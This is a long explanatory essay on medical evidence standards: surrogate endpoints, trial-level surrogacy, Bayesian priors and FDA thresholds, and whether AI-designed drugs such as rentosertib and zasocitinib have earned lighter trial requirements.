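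The same thing happened with a drug for anaemia in kidney failure, as the biostatistician Thomas Fleming describes in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Patients with a 10-point higher haematocrit (the percentage of blood made up of red cells) had a 30% lower risk of death. A high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose did, so researchers could expect at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher, probably because the drug also promoted blood clots.

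### Comparing effects across trials

To test trial-level surrogacy, researchers collect randomized trials that measured both the marker and survival. They plot each trial as a point showing how much the treatment improved the marker (horizontal axis) and survival (vertical axis) relative to the comparison group. They then fit a line through the points and calculate R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the marker effects account for. R² is 1 if every point lies on the line, and near 0 if a treatment's effect on the marker doesn't help predict its effect on survival.

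A regulator can also use the line to decide how large an effect on the marker to require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drugs which cut the rate of tumour progression by 40% have cut the death rate by 22% on average. Because the points are scattered, a new drug with the same effect on progression might cut the death rate by anything from almost nothing to 40%. A drug that cut progression by 20% might do anything from cutting the death rate by 30% to raising it by 15%. The regulator could therefore predict longer survival only for drugs that cut progression by at least 40%. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* calls this minimum the surrogate threshold effect.

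The table gives results for several cancers. The liver figures come from *Surrogacy of one-year survival for overall survival in advanced hepatocellular carcinoma* and the others from Buyse and colleagues. The last column applies the cut-offs of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, as described in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. The institute considers a marker reliable if the whole 95% range for R² is above about 0.72, and invalid if it is entirely below 0.49.

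| Cancer | Marker | Outcome to predict | Trials | R² (95% range) | By the German cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced bowel, older trials | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | Reliable |
| Early HER2-positive breast | Time to relapse or death | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Uncertain |
| Advanced liver | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 32 | 0.58 (0.40–0.79) | Uncertain |
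| Advanced bowel, newer analysis | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | Uncertain |
| Advanced liver | Tumour response | Overall survival | 32 | 0.27 (0.03–0.56) | Uncertain |
| Breast, drugs given before surgery | No cancer left at surgery | Time to relapse or death | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | Invalid |

These results are fairly typical. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*, a review of methods, says that tumour response and progression-free survival usually have a weak or moderate trial-level link with overall survival. Naci and colleagues describe the link with quality of life in the same terms. The FDA can therefore learn something about survival from the two markers it relies on most in cancer, but usually not enough to predict whether a particular drug will lengthen life.

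The last row shows that the two kinds of surrogacy can differ widely. Patients with no cancer left at surgery had a 56% lower rate of relapse or death than the others, yet drugs that increased the share of such patients did not predictably delay relapse or death. The FDA accepts this marker for accelerated approval but wants long-term results before granting regular approval. This compromise seems defensible, because a low R² doesn't prove that the marker is unrelated to survival. Doctors who find cancer at surgery may prescribe stronger treatment afterwards. If that treatment works, it helps the comparison group catch up and hides some of the new drug's benefit.

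A good marker is valuable because it can shorten trials. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, which is driven by a growth-promoting protein, it took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that counted relapses as well as deaths could therefore take about half as long.

But a marker can stop being reliable, as the bowel cancer results suggest. In the older trials, patients had only one family of drugs left once their cancer grew, so delaying growth translated almost directly into longer life. Better treatments for patients whose cancer has grown have probably weakened that link. Researchers could see the change only because companies were still running trials that measured survival. If regulators had permanently accepted progression-free survival and stopped asking for survival data, researchers would have had no new data for checking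 the link.

Domike and colleagues found that companies rarely reuse a surrogate outside cancer, so there are often too few trials to plot. If only two or three trials have measured both the marker and patients' health, the regulator has to rely mainly on its understanding of the biology.

### How a marker misleads

Fleming describes several ways a surrogate endpoint can fail. One is that the marker may be only a by-product of the disease. For example, pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have more CD4 cells, but raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy did not reduce transmission, because the count reflected the mother's illness and was not part of how the virus reached the baby.

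A disease may also cause harm in several ways, only one of which involves the marker. Fleming's example is a drug-resistant bacterium that lives in the gut and can cause dangerous blood infections. Testing whether an antibiotic prevents those infections would take more than 1,000 patients, so researchers considered measuring whether it cleared the bacteria from the gut. But the bacteria also live on the skin, and some may remain in the gut at levels too low to detect, so a drug could pass this test and still leave patients at risk of infection.

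A surrogate endpoint can also fail to show a real benefit. Researchers planned to judge gamma-interferon, a treatment for children with a rare immune disorder, by whether it helped the children's blood cells kill bacteria, but they decided to count serious infections as well. The drug cut serious infections by 70% and had no effect on bacterial killing, so a regulator that relied on the surrogate would have rejected a very effective treatment.

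Finally, a drug can do harm that bypasses the marker, as flecainide and the anaemia drug did. This kind of failure is the hardest to anticipate because it depends on the drug as well as the disease. For example, fluoride treatment raised bone density but increased fractures, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. Teslo wants the FDA to accept bone density in place of fractures, which may be justified for drugs of established types.

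Researchers had a similar surprise with cholesterol. Trials of statins had shown that large reductions in LDL ("bad") cholesterol were associated with longer survival. Torcetrapib, which works differently from statins, lowered LDL further when added to one and raised HDL ("good") cholesterol, but patients who took it had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Fleming says a marker should ideally be validated separately for each class of drug.

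This weakens the case for lighter standards, because past trials provide the least evidence about markers for the entirely new classes of therapy that Amodei expects from AI. They provide more evidence about markers for a new molecule that acts on a well-tested target, though the molecule may still have harmful effects of its own.

### Searching for the best score

An AI system that designs drugs can't judge molecules by how long patients live while it searches, so it looks for the molecules that score best on something it can calculate or measure quickly. The more molecules it searches, the more the top molecule's score will tend to overstate its benefit, even if the scores are correct on average.

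Suppose an AI system scores candidate lung cancer drugs by how many months of life each should add, based on its effect on tumours. The true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and about two-thirds of the drugs would lengthen or shorten life by less than a month. Each score is the true effect plus an unrelated error with the same spread. The true benefit of a drug with a very high score is then usually about half its score, because error accounts for the rest.

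Now add a rarer problem. One molecule in 1,000 shrinks tumours in a way that does nothing for survival, and it scores 12 months.

| Molecules searched | Average best score, without the misleading molecules | Average true gain from that molecule | Chance of including at least one misleading molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | 1% |
| 100 | 3.5 months | 1.8 months | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 months | 2.3 months | 63% |
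| 10,000 | 5.4 months | 2.7 months | Over 99.9% |

With ordinary errors alone, a wider search still finds a better molecule. The top scorer's true gain rises from 1.1 months to 2.7, although the overstatement grows by the same amount. A regulator that knew the size of the errors could discount the score. The misleading molecules are a worse problem because they almost always score highest if the search includes them. A team that tested ten molecules would find one in about 1 of every 100 projects, while a team that tested 10,000 would nearly always choose one.

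A trial that measures survival would expose the misleading molecule, but repeating the laboratory test wouldn't, because the molecule really does shrink tumours. Drug companies have long screened large collections of chemicals, so this problem is older than AI, but AI makes very wide searches cheaper.

Supporters of AI design can reasonably reply that a better model of the biology would make smaller errors and might predict the harms that bypass a marker. Using several markers helps too. If the system averaged four markers with unrelated errors, the best of 1,000 ordinary molecules would score 3.6 months and actually add 2.9, an overstatement of 0.7 months instead of 2.3. A molecule that scored misleadingly well on one marker would also be less likely to do so on all four.

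How much this helps depends on whether the errors are unrelated. If half of the error variance came from a source shared by all four markers, the winning molecule would have a predicted gain of 4.1 months and an actual gain of 2.5, an overstatement of 1.6. Markers can share errors because developers built them from the same data or because the markers respond to the same side effect of treatment. One safeguard is to keep a marker out of the AI system's search and check whether the chosen molecule improves that marker too.

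### Six ageing clocks

Rentosertib is a real case in which several markers agree. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In September 2026 the company reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that the drug had also shifted six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood. The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing* (2026) describes these clocks as AI tools for predicting illness and death.

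The blood samples came from 42 of the 71 patients in rentosertib's Phase 2 lung trial. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that the largest effect appeared after four weeks in patients taking 30 mg twice a day. The clocks trained to estimate age gave these patients ages 2.7 to 3.5 years lower than expected. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, told the outlet that adding three years to everyone's life would save more years of life than humanity had lost in all its wars.

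The paper makes a much smaller claim, partly because its referees insisted. According to the referee reports published with Zhavoronkov (2026), *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, the researchers made 54 comparisons across six clocks, three doses and three time points, and 21 were statistically significant. When the researchers randomly shuffled the treatment labels among patients, an average of only 0.15 comparisons were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

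A more serious objection is that treating the lung disease could have produced the same shift. Pulmonary fibrosis changes many of the blood proteins that the clocks use to estimate age, so a drug that eased the disease would make patients look younger on the clocks whether or not it slowed ageing elsewhere in the body. The researchers replied that changes in lung capacity were only weakly related to changes in the clocks. But one referee pointed out that lung capacity is an incomplete measure of health, and that a patient's inflammation could improve even if their lung capacity did not.

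There are other reasons for caution. Several clocks moved partly back towards their starting point by week 12. The dose that helped the lungs most was not the one that shifted the clocks most consistently. The analysis excluded patients who did not complete the trial, including those who stopped because of side effects such as liver damage. The referee who had questioned the ageing claims most eventually accepted the paper because the researchers had addressed the concerns "mainly by backtracking on their claims".

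The agreement among the six clocks is weaker evidence than it seems because they could all be wrong for the same reason. They all read blood from the same 42 people with the same lung disease, so treating the lungs could skew all six readings at once, which is the common source of error in the numerical example. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told The Next Web that the agreement convinced him because the six models share neither their features nor their training data. The referee wrote that they share many input proteins, but the problem with the lungs would remain even if Levitt were right.

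The clocks have patient-level surrogacy, since scores of this kind predict deaths in large populations. Nobody has established trial-level surrogacy for them, and The Next Web notes that no medicines regulator approves drugs on a change in protein-based age. An inexpensive test would be to run the clocks on blood from patients taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the established drugs for pulmonary fibrosis. If those drugs make patients look equally young, the shift probably comes from treating the lung disease. The researchers looked for suitable data on both drugs and found none.

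A more informative test would use stored blood from finished randomized trials of many different drugs, including some that increased deaths, as torcetrapib did. Researchers could plot each drug's effect on the clocks against its effect on survival, new diseases and disability. If the harmful drugs lowered the clocks' estimates of patients' ages, the clocks would be useless for approving new drugs. A high R² between the effects on the clocks and on health across many kinds of drug would be good evidence that the clocks measure something a treatment can usefully change, even if nobody knew exactly how the proteins relate to ageing.

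Rentosertib would still need a trial in people without lung fibrosis. Among adults, the risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so a drug that truly made people three years younger should cut deaths by about 23%. About 2% of people aged around 70 die each year, so a randomized trial in that age group would need roughly 7,300 participants and five years to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

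## Calculating how much evidence a strong prior can replace

A trial with 7,300 participants and five years of follow-up is a lot to require if the drug will almost certainly work. The stronger the prior, the less evidence a regulator could require. We can calculate how much less with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

### What one positive trial proves

Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in one randomized trial each, and 100 of the drugs work, so the prior is 10%. A trial's power is the chance that it comes out positive if the drug works. With 90% power, a common target, 90 of the 100 working drugs pass. The usual threshold lets a useless drug pass one time in 40, or 2.5%, so 22 or 23 of the 900 useless drugs pass too. About 80% of the drugs that pass therefore work. The general formula is:

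chance that the drug works = prior × power ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

The table applies the formula to other priors. The last column gives the highest false-positive rate at which 80% of the drugs that pass one trial would work.

| Prior | After one positive trial | After two positive trials | After one failed trial | Highest false-positive rate that leaves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
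| 10% | 80% | 99.3% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.8% | 4% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 9% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | 48% | No trial needed |

These numbers are the strongest case for lighter standards. A regulator that accepts a drug with a 10% prior after one positive trial takes a one-in-five risk that the drug is useless. If AI-designed products had a 50% prior, the regulator could let the false-positive rate rise to 22.5%, nine times the usual figure, without increasing that risk. Trials could then be about 60% smaller with the same power. With a 90% prior, the regulator could release every product untested and 10% would be useless, compared with 20% of the drugs that had a 10% prior and passed a trial.

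Trials also reject good drugs by chance, which matters more as the prior rises. If 1,000 drugs each had a 90% prior chance of working, trials with 90% power would reject about 98 of the 100 useless ones, but also 90 of the 900 that work. Someone who minded both errors equally would gain almost nothing from the trials, even before counting their cost and delay. Raising the power to 99% would cut the good drugs rejected to nine, but each trial would need about 75% more patients.

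A strong prior also makes failures harder to interpret. A product with a 90% prior that fails an ordinary trial still has a 48% chance of working, so its maker could plausibly blame bad luck and ask to keep it on sale. If the trial has 99% power, that chance drops to 8%. If a regulator releases a product early because of a strong prior, the confirmatory trial needs to be larger than usual, or a failure will leave it unclear whether the product works.

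Ordinary drugs already enter their pivotal trials with a better prior than 10%. In Chancellor's data, 55% of drugs pass Phase 3. With the error rates above, that pass rate implies that about 60% of them work (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.025 = 0.55). The estimate is rough, because companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons and often run more than one Phase 3 trial. But it suggests that a drug with one positive Phase 3 trial already has about a 98% chance of working, at least on the endpoint the trial measured, so the case for accepting one trial instead of two doesn't depend on AI.

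The FDA has moved that way for all drugs. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, explained that the law has allowed approval on one good trial plus "confirmative evidence" since 1997. That evidence can include animal models, knowledge of how the drug works, or results from other drugs of the same class, all of which bear on the prior. By the formula, dropping the second trial is riskier when the prior is low. It reduces the chance that an approved drug works from 99.9% to 97% at a 50% prior, but from 99.3% to 80% at a 10% prior. According to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the agency may still ask for two trials if the drug's mechanism is unclear, the outcome is a surrogate, or the trial has a flaw. These exceptions are sensible because in each case either the prior is weaker or a positive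 result means less.

### A prior that researchers have measured

Human genetics provides one of the best-measured priors in drug development. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes them more or less likely to get a disease. If a drug acts on the protein that gene encodes, the variant is evidence from humans that the drug's target affects the disease.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter et al., 2024) matched 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease, taken from development programs since 2000, against 81,939 known links between genes and traits. Of the pairings that reached Phase 1, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to produce a marketed drug. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause. Genetic support helped most in Phases 2 and 3, where researchers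 test whether a drug works. The benefit also varied by field, with a ratio above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases.

A ratio of 2.6 is valuable to a company choosing what to develop, but it is far too small to replace a trial. If a drug without genetic support has a 6% chance of getting from Phase 1 to the market, a drug with it has about a 16% chance, so about five out of six still fail. If genetic support raised the prior before a pivotal trial from 10% to 26%, the regulator could let the false-positive rate rise from 2.5% to about 8%, and 80% of approved drugs would still work. The trial would need about 30% fewer patients.

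Even that is generous, because the 2.6 ratio covers the whole path from Phase 1 to the market. By Phase 3, earlier trials have already removed many of the drugs that genetic evidence would have counted against, so applying the full ratio there would count the same evidence twice. It would also give impossible results for good candidates, since multiplying a 60% prior by 2.6 gives a probability above 100%.

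Researchers also found most of the genetic support after the drug programs had begun, so the ratio mostly describes the past. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that nobody knows how much choosing targets this way will improve future success. But King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for Mendelian links.

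For an AI system that picks targets from genetic databases, the share of disease-linked genes that make good targets matters more. Minikel and colleagues found that marketed drugs for type 2 diabetes act on 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence, but on only 3 of the 862 genes linked to the disease by large population studies alone. Some of the other genes may yet yield drugs, since companies have tried few of them, but a genetic link by itself is a weak reason to expect success.

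### Large effects and small trials

A trial can also be smaller because the drug works very well, as in the osteoporosis example. Researchers express the size of an effect, d, as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients vary. If patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, a drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 points has an effect size of 0.2, and one that lowers it by 15 points has an effect size of 1.

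With n patients in each group, the difference between the averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/n), in the same units. To hold the false-positive rate at 2.5%, researchers require a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For 90% power, the true effect d must be 1.28 standard errors above that threshold, so d = 3.24 × √(2/n), which rearranges to n ≈ 21 ÷ d².

| Effect size | Fall in blood pressure | Patients in each group | Harm rate still possible if no treated patient has the harm |
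|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 points | 525 | 1 in 175 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 points | 84 | 1 in 28 |
| 1 | 15 points | 21 | 1 in 7 |

An effect five times larger therefore needs a trial only a twenty-fifth of the size, at the same threshold. Raising the effect from 0.2 to 1 cuts the number of patients needed by 96%, far more than the roughly 60% reduction from raising the prior from 10% to 50%.

Past experience gives little reason to plan for large effects. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, argue that treatment effects in trials are known in advance to be small. A company that plans for a large effect and gets a small one will learn little. If it enrols 21 patients per group, expecting an effect of 1, but the true effect is 0.2, the trial has only about a 10% chance of a positive result. That result would require a measured effect of at least 0.6,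 three times the true effect, because a smaller one would not pass the threshold with so few patients. With power this low, a positive result is also weaker evidence. It would raise a 50% prior to 79%, compared with 97% for a trial of the right size.

### Rare harms need many patients

A trial of 42 people may prove that a drug works, but it provides almost no information about uncommon side effects. If a harm affects a share r of patients, the chance that none of n treated patients experiences it is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, so even if none of the n patients is harmed, the true rate could be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For 21 patients, the rule gives 14%, while the exact figure is 13%. Ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 takes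 about 3,000 treated patients.

The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If 300 of the 3,000 patients are over 75, seeing no cases of a harm among those 300 rules out only rates above one in 100 for people of that age. This result also covers only the period in which researchers monitored the patients.

Side effects are even harder to detect when they are also common illnesses. Some patients in a trial would have heart attacks without the drug, so to find out whether the drug causes them, researchers have to compare the rates in the treated and control groups. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 90% power takes about 3,100 patients in each group, however large the drug's benefit is.

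To see how far a strong prior about safety could fill the gap, suppose a developer estimates that one AI-designed drug in 20 causes a serious injury in 1% of users, and that the injury never happens otherwise. With these invented numbers, a trial of 21 treated patients with no such injuries would lower the chance that a given drug is harmful in this way from 5% to about 4%, while an equally clean trial of 300 would lower it to about 0.3%. After the small trial, the regulator would be relying almost entirely on the developer's original estimate.

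Current standards also leave some uncertainty about harm. For long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening, the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) expects about 1,500 people to take a drug before approval, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and at least 100 for a year. By the rule of three, a harm seen in none of those 1,500 people could still affect as many as one in 500. The guideline doesn't expect companies to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000, but it says regulators may need data from more patients if a drug's benefit rests on a surrogate endpoint.

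The FDA accepts less safety data for treatments for deadly diseases. According to its *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), this leaves more uncertainty about side effects, and the right number of patients to study also depends on how novel the treatment is. This complicates the case for lighter standards. Regulators would have reason to want more safety data on the new classes of therapy that Amodei expects, even if they needed fewer patients to prove the benefit.

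### Setting the threshold by the disease

The 80% target used so far is arbitrary. A patient with a fatal cancer and no other treatment may accept a one-in-three chance that a drug is useless, while someone with a mild condition may not accept one in 20. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the false-positive rate should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, given how much each kind of mistake harms patients.

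*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the model in detail. The model assumes a 50% prior probability that a drug has a modest effect of one-eighth of a standard deviation, and a 50% probability that it has side effects but no benefit. It measures harm as lost health, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (death), and ignores financial costs. Approving a useless drug harms each patient by 0.07, an estimate of the average burden from the side effects of medical care. Rejecting a working drug harms each patient by the severity of the disease, which is based on how many people it kills and how much it disables the rest. Larger trials lead to fewer mistakes, but expose more people to useless drugs and make everyone wait longer for good ones. The researchers then found the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest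 expected harm.

The table gives some of the 2015 results. The last column applies the formula from earlier in this section to the model's 50% prior.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients in each group | Share of approved drugs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 78% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 86% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 | 97% |
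| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 | 99% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 99% |

The published version gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On this analysis, the usual 2.5% is much too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lax for the milder ones. That is a good argument against using one threshold for every disease, regardless of who designed the drug.

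The analysis doesn't support small trials, though. A conventional trial for an effect of this size needs 1,345 patients per group, and the best trial for pancreatic cancer needs only about a quarter fewer. Most of the benefit of the relaxed threshold goes to raising power from 90% to almost 99%, rather than to a smaller trial, because missing a working drug for a fatal disease does so much harm. For the milder diseases, the best trials are much larger than the conventional one.

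The results for deadly diseases also depend on a questionable assumption. The model treats the harm of rejecting a working drug as equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it, yet the drug's effect is only one-eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug removed half the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same equations would give a best false-positive rate of about 13%. If it removed a tenth, the rate would be about 4%, close to the conventional figure. A lenient threshold therefore makes most sense for drugs expected to have large effects, which can usually pass a strict threshold anyway.

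The prior matters a lot in this model too. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the prior from 50% to 60% for pancreatic cancer would move the best false-positive rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. A rate above 50% means the regulator would approve some drugs even though patients taking them did slightly worse than the comparison group. They present this as a humane use of better information, but a ten-point change in an estimate that nobody can make precisely would turn the trial into little more than a check for clear failure.

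### Justifying a prior to the FDA

Companies can already use prior information in applications to the FDA. In 2022 the agency approved Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents a recurring gut infection, after a Phase 3 trial whose main analysis formally included Phase 2 data. In January 2026 it proposed general rules for such analyses in a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

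The draft lets companies and the agency agree to judge a trial by the probability that the drug works instead of the usual 2.5% false-positive rate. One measure it suggests is the share of positive trials in which the drug really had an effect, which the formula above calculates. It also allows success criteria that weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, as Isakov and colleagues do.

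In return, the company has to justify its prior. It should set rules for choosing sources before it searches for them, review all the relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug, and show that it didn't pick only the favourable studies. The FDA lists laboratory data and expert opinion as possible sources, but says that anything other than trials designed for regulators may need extra work to show it is reliable. It also suggests sceptical priors where closely related drugs have failed. An AI-designed drug for a target where earlier drugs have failed could therefore start with a lower prior than an ordinary drug, whatever its designer's record.

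*Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of the FDA's decision to treat the prior as information gathered before the study rather than as subjective belief. It also notes that conventional trials use prior information, for example to choose the number of patients. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, complained that the paperwork could discourage companies from using some Bayesian methods, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*. Its objection concerned priors that deliberately contain almost no information, which need less defending. The paperwork is easier to justify for strong priors, because they can overwhelm the trial data.

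In an invented example, a company's AI system predicts that a drug will improve patients' breathing by 0.5 standard deviations, give or take 0.1. A prior that precise counts for as much as a trial with 200 patients per group. The company then tests the drug in a trial with 84 patients per group and finds no difference between the groups. Combining the prior with the trial result gives an estimated effect of 0.35 standard deviations and a probability above 99.99% that the drug helps, so the trial would count as a success even though it found no benefit.

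The FDA calls this situation prior-data conflict and asks companies to simulate it in advance, including the case where the drug does nothing. It describes several ways to discount a prior. The simplest is to count each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. Another is to mix the confident prior with a vague one, so that the confident part loses influence if the trial contradicts it. In the breathing example, the company could give half the weight to its prediction and half to a vague prior centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After the disappointing trial, the probability that the drug helps would then be about 53%.

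### Errors that the formula doesn't count

The false-positive rate in the formula accounts only for chance, not for a surrogate endpoint that improves without helping patients. Suppose that one in five drugs with no clinical benefit still shrink tumours. About 20% of drugs with no clinical benefit would then pass a trial measuring tumour shrinkage, rather than 2.5%. For a drug with a 50% prior, a positive trial would give an 82% chance of clinical benefit instead of 97%. A second positive trial with the same endpoint would raise that only to 83%, because a drug that shrinks tumours without helping patients is likely to pass both trials.

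The formula also assumes the prior is correct, but the company selling the product will often supply it. If the regulator accepts a company's claim of a 50% prior and raises the false-positive rate to 22.5%, then 80% of approved products should work. If the true prior is 10%, only 31% will. Under the ordinary threshold, 80% would have worked even with the lower prior. A strict threshold therefore protects against exaggerated claims, and it is least burdensome when the claims are true and the effects are large.

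Trials also produce the data that priors come from. Minikel and colleagues could measure the value of genetic support only because companies had tested thousands of drugs and most had failed. If regulators released AI-designed products without trials, the share that worked could fall as developers moved on to harder diseases, and it might take years for anyone to notice. A regulator could guard against this by choosing some products at random for full trials. If the trials always gave the right answer, the regulator could be 95% confident after 29 successes in a row that at least nine products in ten worked. With one failure, it would need 46 trials in total to be equally confident.

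## Whether AI-designed drugs have earned a higher prior

A regulator judging whether AI-designed drugs deserve a higher prior would start with their results in human trials, which are limited. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a public list of candidates. Several groups have counted trial results, but their counts depend on which drugs they call AI-designed.

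### What AI contributed

An AI system may choose a drug's target, design the molecule, or only rank molecules that chemists were already considering. Companies use much the same label for all of these. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out that FDA approval records don't show whether a company used AI, so the records can't be used to tell these cases apart. Roland describes a group of programs in which analysts had verified that AI played a part. In most of them AI designed a molecule, typically for a target that scientists already knew. In a smaller number it found the target, and in a handful it did both.

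People disagree about whether even the most advanced candidate, zasocitinib, should be called an AI drug. It is a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that inflames the skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, using physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and Takeda now owns it. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Three experts interviewed by Dermatology Times called the design AI-assisted and said this approach had made the drug more selective.

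Both descriptions are defensible because Nimbus combined a physics simulation, which calculates how a molecule should bind, with machine learning, which predicts it from past examples. But nobody claims that AI chose the target. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps immune cells signal to each other. Many companies were pursuing TYK2, according to BioPharma Dive, and the FDA approved the first TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, in 2022. Zasocitinib's success is therefore at most evidence of AI's ability to design molecules, and almost no evidence of its ability to work out what drives disease.

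### Success rates by phase

The most cited count comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), in which Jayatunga and colleagues looked at drugs from "AI-native" biotech companies, which built their research around AI from the start. They put the success rate at 80–90% in Phase 1, well above the industry's historical average, and about 40% in Phase 2, which they considered normal. According to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, the Phase 1 figure is based on 21 successes among the 24 molecules that had finished that phase by December 2023.

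Chance is unlikely to explain the Phase 1 result. With 21 successes in 24, the true rate is probably between 68% and 97%, compared with an industry rate of 47% in Chancellor's data. Selection could explain some of the difference. Before 2020, most of the AI drugs in trials were existing drugs for which AI had found a new use, and a drug that people have already taken is much less likely to fail a first safety test. Passing Phase 1 is also partly the company's decision, and a small company with one or two drugs has more reason to continue after a mediocre result than a large one with fifty. Companies may also be quicker to advertise AI's role in drugs that are doing well.

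The Phase 2 figure comes from only ten completed trials, so four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Jayatunga and colleagues called the 40% rate ordinary, while the investment data firm PitchBook called it an improvement on the industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Ten drugs with a 29% success rate would produce at least four successes about a third of the time, so neither reading has much support.

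Roland's newer count, from May 2026, avoids some of these problems. It compares AI-enabled programs at small companies with other programs at companies of the same kind and size, and it doesn't rely on the companies' own labels. AI-enabled programs passed Phase 1 75% of the time over the latest three years, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In Phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse. The group is still small, but two counts using different methods now show that AI-designed drugs do better in Phase 1 and about the same in Phase 2.

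If 75% of drugs passed Phase 1 and the later rates in Chancellor's data stayed the same, 10.6% of programs would reach the market instead of 6.7%, which would be a worthwhile gain. But the proposals to relax evidence standards mostly concern the pivotal trial, and a drug in that trial has already passed Phase 1. The relevant prior is its chance of passing Phase 3, and the counts are no evidence that AI has raised that chance.

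### Good molecules and wrong targets

Santoro (2026), writing in the economics publication ProMarket, gives a plausible explanation for the gap between the phases. A drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the idea about the disease is wrong. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is stable, binds to its target and avoids causing harm elsewhere in the body. These properties depend largely on chemistry and physics, where the rules are known and there are huge collections of past results to learn from.

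Phase 2 trials test whether hitting the target changes the disease. Data on this are scarce because the only direct way to get them is to give patients a drug that hits the target, and most targets have never been tested that way. A perfect molecule for the wrong target will pass Phase 1 easily and then do nothing for patients.

Santoro draws this division too sharply, because a better molecule can also be more effective. Takeda tested zasocitinib directly against Sotyktu, which blocks the same enzyme. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. Nimbus had long argued that a more selective molecule would let doctors safely use higher doses. AI could raise Phase 2 success rates in this way without any new understanding of disease, provided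 companies use it on targets that already have a drug.

### The main candidates

| Drug and disease | What AI contributed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped design the molecule | Phase 3 succeeded; FDA decision due by March 2027 |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Refined the antibody | Phase 3; results due late 2028 to early 2029 |
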